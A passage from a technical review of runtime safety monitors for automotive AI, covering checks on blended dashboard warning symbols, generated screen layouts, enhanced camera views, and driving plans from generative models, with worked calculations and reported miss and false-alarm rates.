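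The result depended on how the monitor used the output of the network's first layer, which consists of 64 groups of numbers, one for each feature the layer detects. The main version of the monitor fits a single PCA to all 64 groups together, while a faster version fits a separate PCA to each group and uses only a few.

| Version of the monitor | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| One PCA for all 64 features | No fooling image in 10,000 generations |
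| Separate PCAs, and all of those used must accept the image | No fooling image in 10,000 generations |
| Separate PCAs, and one acceptance is enough | A fooling image in fewer than 100 generations |

The genetic algorithm tried 10 million candidates, in 10,000 generations of 1,000 images each. It found nothing for the first two versions, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that no such image exists. There are vastly more possible images of 128 × 128 pixels, and a search method that used the network's internal calculations might do better.

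The images that fooled the weakest version were made of random pixel values, and the researchers expect a driver to notice such images. In another test, they limited the faulty pixels to 5%, 20% or 50% of an otherwise empty background, and the search again found nothing the monitor would accept. An almost blank region is more dangerous because the driver would have no sign that a warning should be there. The faster version therefore seems suitable for a symbol such as the high-beam indicator, and Bürkle and colleagues suggest using all the features for a critical warning such as brake failure.

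### Written limits on colour, contrast and size

An engineer can also write a tolerance for a blended telltale without any training images. In the opening example, the screen's red value is 0.8 × 200 plus 20% of the map's red value. The map's value is between 0 and 255, so the screen's value must be between 160 and 211. A pixel inside the symbol with a red value of 90 is therefore an error, whatever the map looks like. The same calculation gives limits for green and blue. It also checks position, because the limits apply to the pixels where the symbol belongs.

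These limits become less useful as the telltale becomes more transparent. At 50% opacity, the permitted range for red is 100 to 227, and many map pixels would fall within it even if the telltale were missing. A real version would also have to allow for rounding and colour correction.

A telltale can pass this test and still be hard to read, for example when the map behind it is nearly as bright as the symbol, so engineers also need limits on legibility. *An HMI Personalization Concept for Increasing Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Sahoo, Gallina and Sheikh-Bahaei, 2026) proposes limits for a system that alerts truck and bus drivers to pedestrians and cyclists close in front of the vehicle as it moves off. An icon should be at least 20 arc-minutes high at a viewing distance of 60 to 90 cm, with strokes of 7 arc-minutes. The contrast ratio should be at least 4.5:1 by day and 7:1 at night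 or in glare. These are design targets, not legal limits, and the researchers have yet to confirm them with representative groups of drivers.

An object that fills an angle θ at distance d has height h = 2d × tan(θ/2). For 20 arc-minutes (a third of a degree) at 75 cm, this gives 2 × 750 mm × tan(10 arc-minutes) ≈ 4.4 mm. On a screen with 6 pixels per millimetre, the icon must be at least 27 pixels tall, which a monitor can easily check.

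The minimum symbol size in pixels depends on how far the driver sits from the display. At 90 cm, the same 27 pixels fill only about 17 arc-minutes, so a monitor that doesn't measure the driver's position should use the longest distance and require 32 pixels. Stroke width may be the stricter limit. At 75 cm, a stroke 7 arc-minutes wide is about 1.5 mm thick. A vertical line through the middle of a brake symbol crosses the circle twice and the exclamation mark's bar and dot once each. If each of these four sections must be at least 1.5 mm thick, the symbol has to be more than 6 mm tall, even with no gaps between them.

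Contrast is harder to guarantee. Suppose the telltale has a luminance (brightness per unit area) of 60 candelas per square metre and an opacity of 80%. The contrast ratio here is the telltale's luminance on the screen divided by that of the map around it.

| Situation | Symbol on screen | Map around it | Contrast ratio | Meets the daytime target of 4.5:1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark map | 49 | 5 | 9.8:1 | Yes |
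| Grey map | 51 | 15 | 3.4:1 | No |
| Bright map | 56 | 40 | 1.4:1 | No |
| Dark map, with reflected sunlight adding 20 to both | 69 | 25 | 2.8:1 | No |

In the second and third rows, the software has drawn the telltale as designed, but the driver may not be able to read it. A contrast check would catch this, but a check for rendering errors alone would not. In the fourth row, neither check would help, because the reflection isn't in the pixels. The monitor would need a light sensor and an estimate of how much light the screen reflects.

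A display can also meet every legibility limit while showing the wrong symbol, such as an anti-lock symbol when the brakes have failed.

### Image descriptors

A monitor can check a symbol's identity without comparing every pixel by using image descriptors, which are short numerical summaries calculated by a fixed formula. Conrad and colleagues describe a method that stores reference telltales in the display and calculates two kinds of descriptor for both the reference and the picture. Global descriptors give the difference in colour and contrast. Boundary descriptors represent the symbol's outline, and comparing them gives a match percentage.

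A simple boundary descriptor measures the distance from the centre of a shape to its edge in eight directions. For a square 20 pixels wide, the distances alternate between 10 and about 14 pixels, while for a circle of the same width they are all 10. If the display draws the square twice as large, the distances alternate between 20 and about 28, which is the same pattern at twice the scale. The monitor can therefore accept a larger square and still reject a circle.

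According to Conrad and colleagues, existing versions of this method can monitor up to 20 telltales at once and tolerate scaling, moderate distortion and changes of colour. Engineers choose how much of each to allow, but any variation they allow can hide a fault. Colour changes matter in particular because a red telltale usually signals a more urgent problem than an amber one. The usual brake and anti-lock symbols both have a circle between two curved lines, so a descriptor of the outer shape alone could match one to the other. To distinguish them, the descriptor would have to include the exclamation mark or the letters inside the circle.

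A moving map adds another difficulty, because the monitor must find the symbol's outline before it can describe the shape. If a red road on the map touches the edge of a red telltale, a simple method may treat them as one shape and raise a false alarm. A solid dark border around the symbol would help prevent this.

Epson's *Telltale Monitoring IC(S2D13V02)* describes a commercial chip that checks telltales even over a changing background such as a map. Engineers can set its error threshold according to visibility. If the chip finds a fault, it notifies the main processor and can draw a new telltale over the faulty one. The product page gives no error rates and doesn't explain how the chip measures visibility.

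Bürkle and colleagues mention descriptors as an alternative to their method but don't compare the two. Running both on the same 11,700 images would help show whether blended telltales require a learned monitor. So far, Intel's experiment shows only that a learned monitor can handle them.

### Keeping telltales out of the blend

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving conventional software sole control of the area where the telltales appear. Apple's *Meet the next generation of CarPlay architecture* describes such a division for a system in which an iPhone supplies content for all the driver's screens. CarPlay poses a problem similar to that of a generative model, because the car manufacturer doesn't control everything the phone draws.

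The design has several layers. The phone sends maps and media as video, while a program in the car draws the gauges using images and scripts supplied by the phone. Camera views come from the car. The car's own system draws the telltales in a separate layer and places it over everything else. Apple (2025) announced that CarPlay Ultra, which uses this design, was available with new Aston Martin orders in the US and Canada.

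Drawing a telltale on a front layer prevents the phone's content from covering it, provided that the car's software combines the layers correctly. The telltale's pixels are fixed only if it also has a solid background. The ordinary CRC check then works again, even if a generative model draws the rest of the screen.

The reserved area protects only what is inside it. In Apple's design, the speedometer is outside the telltale layer and depends on the phone's images and scripts. The car checks that these files are authentic before using them, but an authentic file can still contain a mistake. A generated display could also undermine a correct telltale by showing a similar symbol next to it, or by showing a message that the brakes are fine.

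A car can instead blend its telltales freely and switch to a solid background only after an alarm, as Bürkle and colleagues suggest. This keeps the attractive design in normal use, but it works only if the first monitor detects the fault. Always redrawing the symbol on a solid background avoids this dependence but amounts to reserving an area of the display. In either case, the solid background hides whatever is behind it, which hardly matters on a map but could hide a child in a rear-view camera image.

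### Checking a generated layout before drawing it

A generative model can produce a description of the screen instead of pixels, such as a list of items with their positions, sizes, colours and text. A non-learned checker can test this list against written rules, and conventional software draws the screen only if the list passes.

Suppose the area reserved for the brake telltale runs from 900 to 1,020 pixels across the screen and from 600 to 700 pixels down. The model generates a layout with a tyre-pressure notice from 800 to 1,100 pixels across and from 560 to 660 down. The two rectangles overlap in both directions, so the checker rejects the layout before the driver sees it. The checker would accept the notice in many other positions, so it doesn't need a single correct layout for comparison. Other rules could set a minimum text size, forbid flashing or limit the number of items.

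Sahoo and colleagues' proposal suggests how to choose such rules, although it concerns personalised rather than generated displays. It separates what the software may adjust, such as an icon's size within legibility limits, from what it may not, such as the meaning of a telltale. *VLM-driven risk-adaptive HUD interactions for trust calibration* applies a similar restriction to a learned model. In that 2026 study, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, judged how risky a driving scene was and then adjusted a head-up display within a fixed set of design parameters. A checker could easily test each parameter against its permitted range.

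These rules can't detect whether the content is true or helpful. The notice "Tyre pressure normal" can have the right size, colour and position while a tyre is losing air. Engineers could restrict the model to a list of approved messages and check each message it chooses against the vehicle data, but this removes much of the reason for using a generative model. The checker may also accept two layouts that are each fine alone but confusing when the display alternates between them every few seconds, unless a rule limits how often the screen can change. The software may still draw an accepted layout incorrectly, so safety-related items also need a check of the finished pixels.

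Eclipse S-CORE's *Requirements*, from an open-source project for vehicle software, requires the platform to validate every action a large language model generates against the relevant domain's policies before carrying it out. The validation is rated ASIL B, while running the model is rated QM, so the safety case depends on the check rather than the model. The rule covers only actions and would have to be extended to layouts. It is also only a requirement, with no trial showing how well such a check works.

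The trials of generated displays measured how people responded, so they provide no evidence about whether a monitor would catch a dangerous layout. In *Generated User Interfaces for Human-AI Interaction in Cars*, Lerch and colleagues (2025) gave 21 people in a driving simulator warnings about motion sickness before or during curvy stretches of road. Warnings that adapted to what the person was doing reduced symptoms compared with fixed ones. The head-up display study had 22 online participants and found differences in mental effort, trust and perceived safety.

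When a network draws the pixels directly, there is no list to check beforehand. The remaining options are to reserve an area for the critical symbols or to test the finished picture.

### Comparing an enhanced camera view with the raw frame

For a camera view, the monitor can compare the finished picture with the raw frame from before processing. Axmann, Langner and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced methods for safe visualization on automotive displays*, explain that existing systems check only that the data arrive intact. For example, the camera can embed a changing watermark in the picture, and the display switches off if the watermark is missing. They argue that a wider safeguard also needs a perceptual check, which assesses how a change affects what a person can see.

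*CD2* (Xu, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) presents a check that any object visible in the original picture is still visible in the processed one. In the paper's example, an adjustment meant to improve contrast makes pedestrians hard to see, and an added graphic covers a vehicle.

The monitor divides the raw frame into 96 patches. In each patch, it measures how sharply the brightness changes at every pixel and counts the pixels in each of 16 categories, from weak to strong changes. It does this separately for horizontal and vertical changes. The counts take up about 5 kB, which is small enough to send to the display with the 4 MB picture. There, the monitor repeats the count on the processed picture and compares the two. If a category contains a share r of the patch's pixels in the raw frame and a share p in the processed one, the difference for the patch is the sum of r × ln(r/p) over all the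 categories, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The non-learned version of the method, CD²-A, adds up the differences for all patches.

A simplified example with only two categories, weak and strong edges, shows the difficulty. Each patch in a 1,920 × 720 picture is 120 × 120 pixels. Suppose strong edges make up 2% of every patch, and adding or removing a pedestrian about 60 pixels tall changes that share by 1.5 percentage points.

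| Change | Strong edges in an affected patch | Difference in that patch | Total for the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a pedestrian from one patch | 2% to 0.5% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Invent a pedestrian in one patch | 2% to 3.5% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Sharpen the whole picture slightly | 2% to 3% | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| Brighten a night scene strongly | 2% to 10% | 0.051 | 4.9 |

If the monitor uses the total, useful sharpening scores about 15 times as high as erasing a pedestrian. Checking each patch separately is better, since a limit of 0.01 per patch would accept the slight sharpening and catch the erased pedestrian. But it would miss the invented pedestrian and reject the brightened night scene, which may be the enhancement the driver needs most. The counts also omit the position of each edge within its patch, so a pedestrian could move up to 120 pixels sideways without changing the counts.

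In the first of two tests, Xu and colleagues compared the method's scores with people's ratings of image quality in three public collections. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61 to 0.85 for CD²-A and 0.90 to 0.96 for a learned version. The learned version had the advantage of training on other images from the same collection.

The second test is more relevant to driving. Seven people looked at street scenes on a car display and increased the strength of a processing operation until they could no longer make out all the important details. They did this for 25 images each with contrast adjustment, JPEG compression and blurring. For each operation, the scores at this point were similar enough to suggest a threshold, but the threshold differed between operations. The monitor therefore needs an input that identifies which operation the software has applied.

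This is a problem for learned enhancement, because a network may brighten, sharpen and remove noise at once, and by different amounts in different parts of the picture. The tests also didn't cover invented objects, because none of the three operations produces them. The results therefore support using the method to detect excessive contrast adjustment, compression or blur, but they don't show how it would perform on a network's output.

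A stricter rule could require every clear edge in the raw frame to appear in the processed picture, which would catch the removal of a clearly visible pedestrian while still allowing new detail. Invented objects are harder to rule out. In a night picture, a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the background by only 4 brightness levels, while random sensor noise varies by 3. A network that makes the faint pedestrian visible and one that turns a patch of noise into a pedestrian both produce a strong edge where the raw frame has a faint one. To tell the two apart, the monitor would need evidence from outside the frame, such as lidar points at the same position or earlier frames in which the noise was different.

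## Checking driving plans produced by generative models

As with generated layouts, several different driving plans can be acceptable. Suppose a box 0.6 m wide lies in the road. A car 2 m wide can pass with its centre 2 m to the left or right of the box's centre, leaving a gap of 0.7 m. If a monitor used the left-hand path as its reference, it would reject the right-hand path for being 4 m away, yet a path only 1 m from the reference could hit the box.

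Some recent models interpret the scene and propose a path together. A world-action model generates a short video of the predicted scene along with the car's path. A vision-language-action model takes images and text and may output a written explanation as well as a path. Neither has to output a list of obstacles, so a monitor like Perception Simplex may have nothing to compare with its lidar detections. Many of these models also generate plans by random sampling, so the same scene can produce a different path each time.

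A monitor can still check each proposed path for the properties that every acceptable path must have. The car must not hit the box or leave the road, whichever side it passes on.

### A distance rule that needs correct inputs

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses some of these properties as formulas. For two cars in one lane, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, speeds up at a_max in the meantime, and then brakes at only a comfortable rate, b_min. If the rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f, the gap must be at least

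d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. When the gap is smaller, the rear car must respond by braking.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 s, and a_max, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The required gap is then about 40 m. If the front car is stationary, it is about 65 m. If a detector wrongly reports the stationary car as moving at 20 m/s, the monitor would accept a gap of 45 m, which is about 20 m too short.

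*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves safety for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other. The proofs concern the cars' true speeds and positions, so they don't protect against a detector that reports the wrong ones. The safe-distance formula also depends on assumptions about other drivers. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains that the safe distance follows from simple mechanics only if the response time and the acceleration and braking limits are known.

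### How DriveReferee tests a plan

Official evaluators of driving plans already have a rule for collisions and for leaving the road. They apply it to recorded data that give the true layout of the scene, which a moving car doesn't have. Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReferee*, therefore use a neural network to estimate the layout, but keep the hand-written rule. They tested this on a world-action model that uses a single front camera. The check works as follows:

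1. A neural network turns the camera images into a map of the surroundings seen from above, divided into 0.4 m cells. One layer marks where the car may drive. Other layers mark the cells that vehicles occupy now and at eight later moments over the next four seconds.
2. A program simulates how the car would follow the proposed path from its current speed, because a car can't follow every path exactly.
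3. At each simulated position, the program looks up the car's four corners and its centre on the map. If any of these points is off the road or in an occupied cell, the position counts as a violation.
4. The program measures the clearance, which is the shortest distance from any of the points to a cell that the car must not enter. Clearance is zero once a point has entered one.
5. If there is a violation, or the clearance is 0.4 m or less, the monitor raises an alarm and the model draws a second plan. The program tests both plans on the same map. It switches to the second if that has fewer violations, or the same number and at least 0.4 m more clearance.

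In one test scene, the first plan crossed the edge of the road by 0.40 m, and the second stayed 1.26 m inside it. The program chose the second. If both plans had left the road, the car would still have followed one of them, because the design has no fallback.

Steps 2 to 5 contain no trained parameters, so the decision rule is non-learned, but the map is learned. If the network leaves a truck off the map, a plan that drives into the truck has no violations and may have plenty of clearance. The plan and the map also depend on the same camera, so mud on the lens could spoil both. Yu and colleagues describe the occupancy layers as showing vehicles only, which suggests the check would not stop the car from hitting a pedestrian.

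The five points also leave gaps. Suppose a motorcycle 0.8 m wide stands directly in front of a car 2 m wide and 5 m long. The car's front corners pass 0.6 m to either side of it, and the centre point is 2.5 m behind the bumper. A plan that stops with the bumper 1 m into the motorcycle would therefore be counted as having no violation, and its measured clearance would be above the 0.4 m limit. Adding points along the bumper would fix this.

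### How well its verdicts match the official ones

The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, whose official evaluator uses the true positions of roads and vehicles. Yu and colleagues took 1,060 scenes in which the driving model had failed at least one official safety test and sampled five plans for each scene. To test the rule separately from the learned map, they ran it with the true map.

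The rule agreed with the official evaluator on 91.0% of verdicts. Calling every plan safe would have produced 73.5% agreement, so the errors for each check are more informative than the overall agreement rate.

| Check | Precision (share of reported violations that were real) | Recall (share of real violations reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the road | 99.5% | 63.1% |
| Collision | 93.1% | 79.2% |

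The violations the rule reported were therefore almost always real, but it missed about 37% of road departures and 21% of collisions, even with a perfect map. The coarse grid probably explains some of these misses, because a corner of the vehicle 20 cm over the road edge can still fall in a cell marked as road.

The predicted map adds further errors. Across the benchmark's 12,146 scenes, the clearance from the road edge differed by an average of 0.50 m between the predicted map and the true one, more than the 0.40 m that triggers an alarm. Comparing two plans on the same map helps because an error in the position of the road edge can affect both equally, but it doesn't help when the map omits a truck that both plans hit.

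False alarms are common too. The complete system raised an alarm in 34.3% of scenes, although its final plans failed the official road or collision test in only about 2%. Roughly nine in ten alarms must therefore have been for acceptable plans. This is tolerable if the system only takes time to generate and test another plan after each alarm, but a car that braked every time would be unusable.

### Whether to learn the rule as well

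The usual alternative is a learned verifier, a network trained to score plans directly. To compare the two, Yu and colleagues gave each method the same two plans for every scene and allowed about the same number of extra draws. They measured the effect on EPDMS, a driving score out of 100 that combines safety, progress and comfort. Without selection, the model scored 90.69.

The hand-written rule added 0.30 points, while the best two learned verifiers added 0.23 and 0.26. None of the learned verifiers was significantly better than the rule. Three simple methods that did not use the map, such as choosing the smoother plan, added almost nothing.

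The learned verifiers in this comparison had to interpret the images as well as judge the plan. Another verifier was therefore trained with the same predicted map that the rule received, using 66,385 plans labelled by the official evaluator. It scored 0.01 points below the rule, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 below to 0.14 above. The two methods chose the same plan in 83.4% of scenes. When trained on only 5% of the data, the learned verifier gave no benefit.

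This is good evidence that a network doesn't need to learn a geometric rule that engineers can write down. Every gain in the comparison was small, though, so it doesn't show that the monitor makes driving much safer. Before any training with the referee, selection fixed a safety failure in 53 scenes and introduced one in 9, a net improvement of 44 scenes out of 12,146, or fewer than 4 in 1,000. Most of the remaining and new failures came from mismatches between the predicted map and the real scene.

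The referee was more useful in training. The researchers sampled five plans for each training scene, tested them on the true map, and trained the model to prefer a safe plan with plenty of clearance over an unsafe one that resembled the human driver's path. This raised the score by 0.92 points.

After this training, selection while driving added no measurable benefit. It changed EPDMS by −0.04 points, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.04, and the result on an older version of the score was also compatible with no effect. With the true map, selection still added 0.08 points, so errors in the predicted map partly explain the lack of benefit. The training had presumably also removed many of the faults that the rule could detect, leaving those that it misses. Engineers who train a model with its own monitor should therefore remeasure the monitor's miss rate afterwards.

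These tests covered only the next four seconds of each drive, with other vehicles repeating their recorded movements whatever the car did. The rule doesn't cover traffic lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. It also doesn't check whether the car makes progress, so it would accept a plan to stand still on an empty motorway.

### Why drawing again can fail

Generating another plan after an alarm is less disruptive than braking, but its safety depends on how often the model generates unsafe plans. Suppose a monitor misses 30% of unsafe plans and rejects 5% of safe ones. The table shows the monitor's results for 1,000 plans.

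| | 10% of proposals are unsafe | 90% of proposals are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans accepted | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 |
| Safe plans accepted | 855 of 900 | 95 of 100 |
| Share of accepted plans that are unsafe | 30/885 ≈ 3% | 270/365 ≈ 74% |

A plan that passes the monitor is more likely to be unsafe in a hard scene than in an easy one. When a monitor with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f accepts a plan, the odds that the plan is unsafe are multiplied by m/(1 − f), which is about 0.32 here. In an easy scene, odds of 1 to 9 fall to about 1 to 28, but in a hard scene, odds of 9 to 1 fall only to about 3 to 1.

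Each new draw also gives the monitor another chance to miss a fault. If 90% of proposals are unsafe and the car brakes after the first rejection, it follows an unsafe plan 27% of the time. Allowing a second draw raises this to 44%, a third raises it to 55%, and unlimited draws raise it to the 74% in the table. In the easy scene, the figure rises only from 3.0% to 3.4%. A limit of one or two draws therefore has little downside in easy scenes and prevents much of the harm in hard ones.

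In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, in simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. Of the plans the model generated, 58.1% entered the space the obstacle occupied. At that rate, about 30% of the plans accepted by the monitor above would be unsafe.

The calculation assumes that each draw is independent and that the monitor misses faults at random. In practice, a bad scene can make every draw unsafe. The paper reports that every hazard scene produced a collision path when the obstacle was 8 to 12 m away. It also reports that in 21.5% of the recorded scenes, all six plans entered the obstacle's space, so no method of choosing among them could have found a safe one. This figure is hard to reconcile with the report that only 2.5% of plans did so in the main set of recorded scenes,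 and it may come from a different test setting.

The planned distance depended mainly on how fast the car had been going, even though the model seems to have detected obstacles. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal image data whether an obstacle was present, and the obstacle often appeared in the model's written reasoning. Sampling another plan from the same model doesn't change this dependence on past speed.

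Cercola and colleagues instead changed how the model generates plans. As the model formed a path, a formula pushed it towards stopping before the obstacle. When the formula was given the obstacle's exact position, the share of unsafe plans fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining unsafe plans were at a distance of 8 m, where some obstacles left no room to stop. In 24 simulated drives in which the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 to none. A real car would have to estimate the obstacle's position. The researchers trained small networks to do this from the model's image data. These networks worked at new sites in the same simulator but did not work reliably in another simulator.

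The study also found a weakness in tests that only check for collisions. When a different model, VaVAM, received the same video frame over and over, none of its plans hit the obstacle, because they were too short to reach it. In other tests, VaVAM avoided obstacles by leaving the road. A monitor that selects plans by a collision test alone would favour both kinds of plan.

### When the monitor makes driving worse

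Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, tested monitors on LMDrive, a model that drives a simulated car using camera images, lidar and written instructions such as "Turn left at intersection". Their main monitor followed the Simplex pattern, with a rule-based driving program as the fallback. It had two hand-written rules:

- Before a left or right turn, the end of the planned path must point at least 20° in that direction.
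- If the software is applying the throttle, the car must start moving within about 1.5 seconds.

The researchers logged 96 runs with no violations of either rule, but the car completed less than half of its route on average. The two rules did not test for whatever went wrong.

The monitor could still affect the car, because the software around it always limited steering to 80% of the maximum and throttle to 90%. Li and colleagues scored each drive from 0 to 100, based on the distance completed and the traffic violations. With LMDrive's usual instructions, adding the monitor changed the score very little. With more detailed descriptions of nearby hazards, LMDrive scored 40.45 without the monitor and 35.74 with it.

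Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the steering limit. They say that the better descriptions led the model to steer sharply around hazards, and that the limit cut these manoeuvres short. This is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test without the limit. The confidence intervals of the two scores also overlap slightly, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Engineers should nevertheless test such limits separately from the monitor's alarms, because a limit can change the driving even when no alarm occurs.

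A second monitor in the study braked whenever the time to collision fell below 2 seconds. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. This monitor lowered the score by about 32%, from 32.49 to 22.02. The car kept stopping for false alarms until the simulator ended the drive because the car was blocked. Traffic violations also became worse.

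A fixed time limit makes a car in slow traffic brake earlier than it needs to. At 5 m/s, a car reaches the 2-second limit 10 m from a stationary obstacle, although it can stop in about 2 m by braking at 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, it reaches the limit at 40 m and needs about 33 m to stop. A rule based on stopping distance, like the one in Perception Simplex, would let the slow car get closer before braking.

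### Checking the plan against the model's stated reasons

Some developers use learned monitors to check driving plans. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer that verifies the paths a generative model produces in its self-driving cars. Waymo (2026) calls a safety system that monitors every proposed path "AI-based", so at least part of it is presumably learned.

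One research design takes its specification from the driving model itself. Alpamayo 1.5 generates a short reason with each plan, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." If the planned path has the car speeding up, either the reason or the path is wrong. For *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from a simulator and labelled them by hand.

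The first difficulty is that a third of the reasons were unreliable, usually because they described something that wasn't there. One reason given was to keep a distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Reasons for keeping to a lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with only 16 of 42 for changing lane.

The researchers tested their monitors only on the 100 pairs with reliable reasons. In 26 of these, the path didn't match the reason. The non-learned monitor searches the reason for about 200 phrases, labels the manoeuvres in the path using speed and curvature limits, and compares the labels with the phrases it found. The best learned monitor uses a trained model to judge whether the reason and the path match, given both of them and measurements of the path's position relative to the lane. The researchers tried four such models.

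| Monitor | Mismatches detected (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching (non-learned) | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Judge: Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Judge: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Judge: Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| Judge: Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Hand-written rules do badly on this task. The phrase-matching monitor missed 65% of the mismatches, and most of its alarms were false. A driver can describe moving left in dozens of ways, and whether a path keeps to its lane depends on the shape of the road. All four judges did better when given the lane measurements. With Claude Opus 5.5, for example, false alarms fell from 15 to 4 because it no longer classified following a bend as a lane change.

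The learned monitors' main weakness is that they are slow. Alpamayo produces ten plans a second, or about 300 in the time the Qwen judge takes to check one. Only Jev 1.14, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, came close to the required speed, but it had the most false alarms.

A path that contradicts its stated reason is also not always unsafe. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and seven of these contradicted their stated reasons. With every judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged those seven, along with 18 to 38 of the 91 safe paths. The other two unsafe paths matched their reasons, so even a perfect consistency check would have accepted them. A hand-written rule that raised an alarm if another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds caught four of the nine unsafe paths and flagged 33 safe ones. Nine unsafe paths are too few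 for a precise comparison. Of another 15 unsafe paths picked from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitor flagged 7 to 10, depending on the judge.

The check looks more promising for the fault that Cercola and colleagues found. When they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. A monitor that compares reasons with paths could detect this contradiction, but not a case where the model fails to detect the vehicle, outputs that the lane is clear and drives on.

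### Calibrating a vision-language monitor

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that draws the planned path on the front-camera image and asks a separate vision-language model whether the path is safe. The monitor does not rely on the driving model's reasons. The vision-language model might notice a road user whom the perception system has missed, or whose reaction that system would predict wrongly.

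Simply asking a model whether a plan was unsafe worked badly. The test used images from simulated drives and counted a plan as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. Qwen3-VL-8B identified only 4.6% of the unsafe plans, and Cosmos-Reason2-8B identified 39.1%.

The researchers then used conformal prediction, a method that sets an alarm threshold from examples with known outcomes. Suppose engineers have 99 plans that led to collisions, each with a danger score from the monitor, and want to miss at most 10% of such plans. They sort the scores from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the threshold. If a new unsafe plan comes from the same kind of situation as the 99, the chance that its score falls below the threshold is at most 10%. This guarantee holds even if the scores separate unsafe plans from safe ones poorly, but the threshold is then so low that it also flags many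 safe plans.

The full method gets its danger score from a small classifier trained on the vision-language model's internal data. The method also gives more weight to examples that resemble the current scene. The target miss rate for unsafe plans was 10%, and the test used 15,321 images.

| Vision-language model | Unsafe plans flagged before calibration | Unsafe plans flagged after calibration | Safe plans flagged before calibration | Safe plans flagged after calibration |
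|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.6% | 89.6% | 0.3% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 39.1% | 88.4% | 1.9% | 44.5% |

The calibrated monitors came close to the 10% target but rejected about half of the safe plans. With Qwen, about three-quarters of the alarms were false, even though 16% of the test plans were unsafe, far more than in normal driving.

The 10% figure isn't guaranteed for these tests. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that successive images from one drive are related and that the test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios, both of which break the method's assumptions. Conditions on a real road would differ much more from those in the simulator.

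The lower miss rate also does not solve the problem of repeated sampling. The calibrated Qwen monitor misses 10.4% of unsafe plans and accepts 48.2% of safe ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a plan is unsafe by 0.104/0.482, or about 0.22. If 90% of proposed plans were unsafe, about 66% of accepted plans would still be unsafe.

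## What happens after an alarm, and how much protection independence gives

When a monitor rejects a path that leads into a truck, the car is still driving towards the truck. The alarm helps only if the fallback acts in time and doesn't cause a worse accident. The monitor may also fail to raise an alarm if whatever caused the network's error affects the monitor too.

### The time between a fault and a safe state

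ISO 26262 calls the available time the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI), which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. In guidance for one of its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments divides this time into detection and reaction, and says that checks must run often enough for both to fit. A fault can begin just after a check, so a monitor that runs every 0.1 seconds may take that long to detect even an obvious fault.

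Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its network misses a stationary truck 80 m ahead. The car needs 33 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², so it must start braking within the next 47 m, or 2.3 seconds. The monitor and the brakes might use this time as follows.

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next lidar scan | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| Wait for two more failed checks | 0.20 s | 4 m |
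| Compute and decide | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Build up brake pressure | 0.30 s | 6 m |
| Total | 0.65 s | 13 m |

This leaves about 1.7 seconds to spare. The FTTI itself is harder to apply. Without braking, the car would hit the truck after 4 seconds. Braking after 2.3 seconds is soon enough, because the car takes longer to reach the truck as it slows. But if engineers required the car to be stationary within the 4 seconds, it would have to start braking after 0.67 seconds, because stopping takes 3.3 seconds. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to divide up the interval but gives very little guidance on how.

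The interval ends when the hazardous event starts, and engineers commonly set that point by subjective judgement too, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*. For example, a missing brake telltale becomes dangerous when the driver next relies on the brakes, which could be a second or an hour later.

### How a fallback can cause harm

Some systems have an obvious safe state. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes railway software near Gothenburg that consists of two separately written programs. If their results differ, the signals turn red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnects the slat and flap control system, and backup procedures let the crew fly on and land safely.

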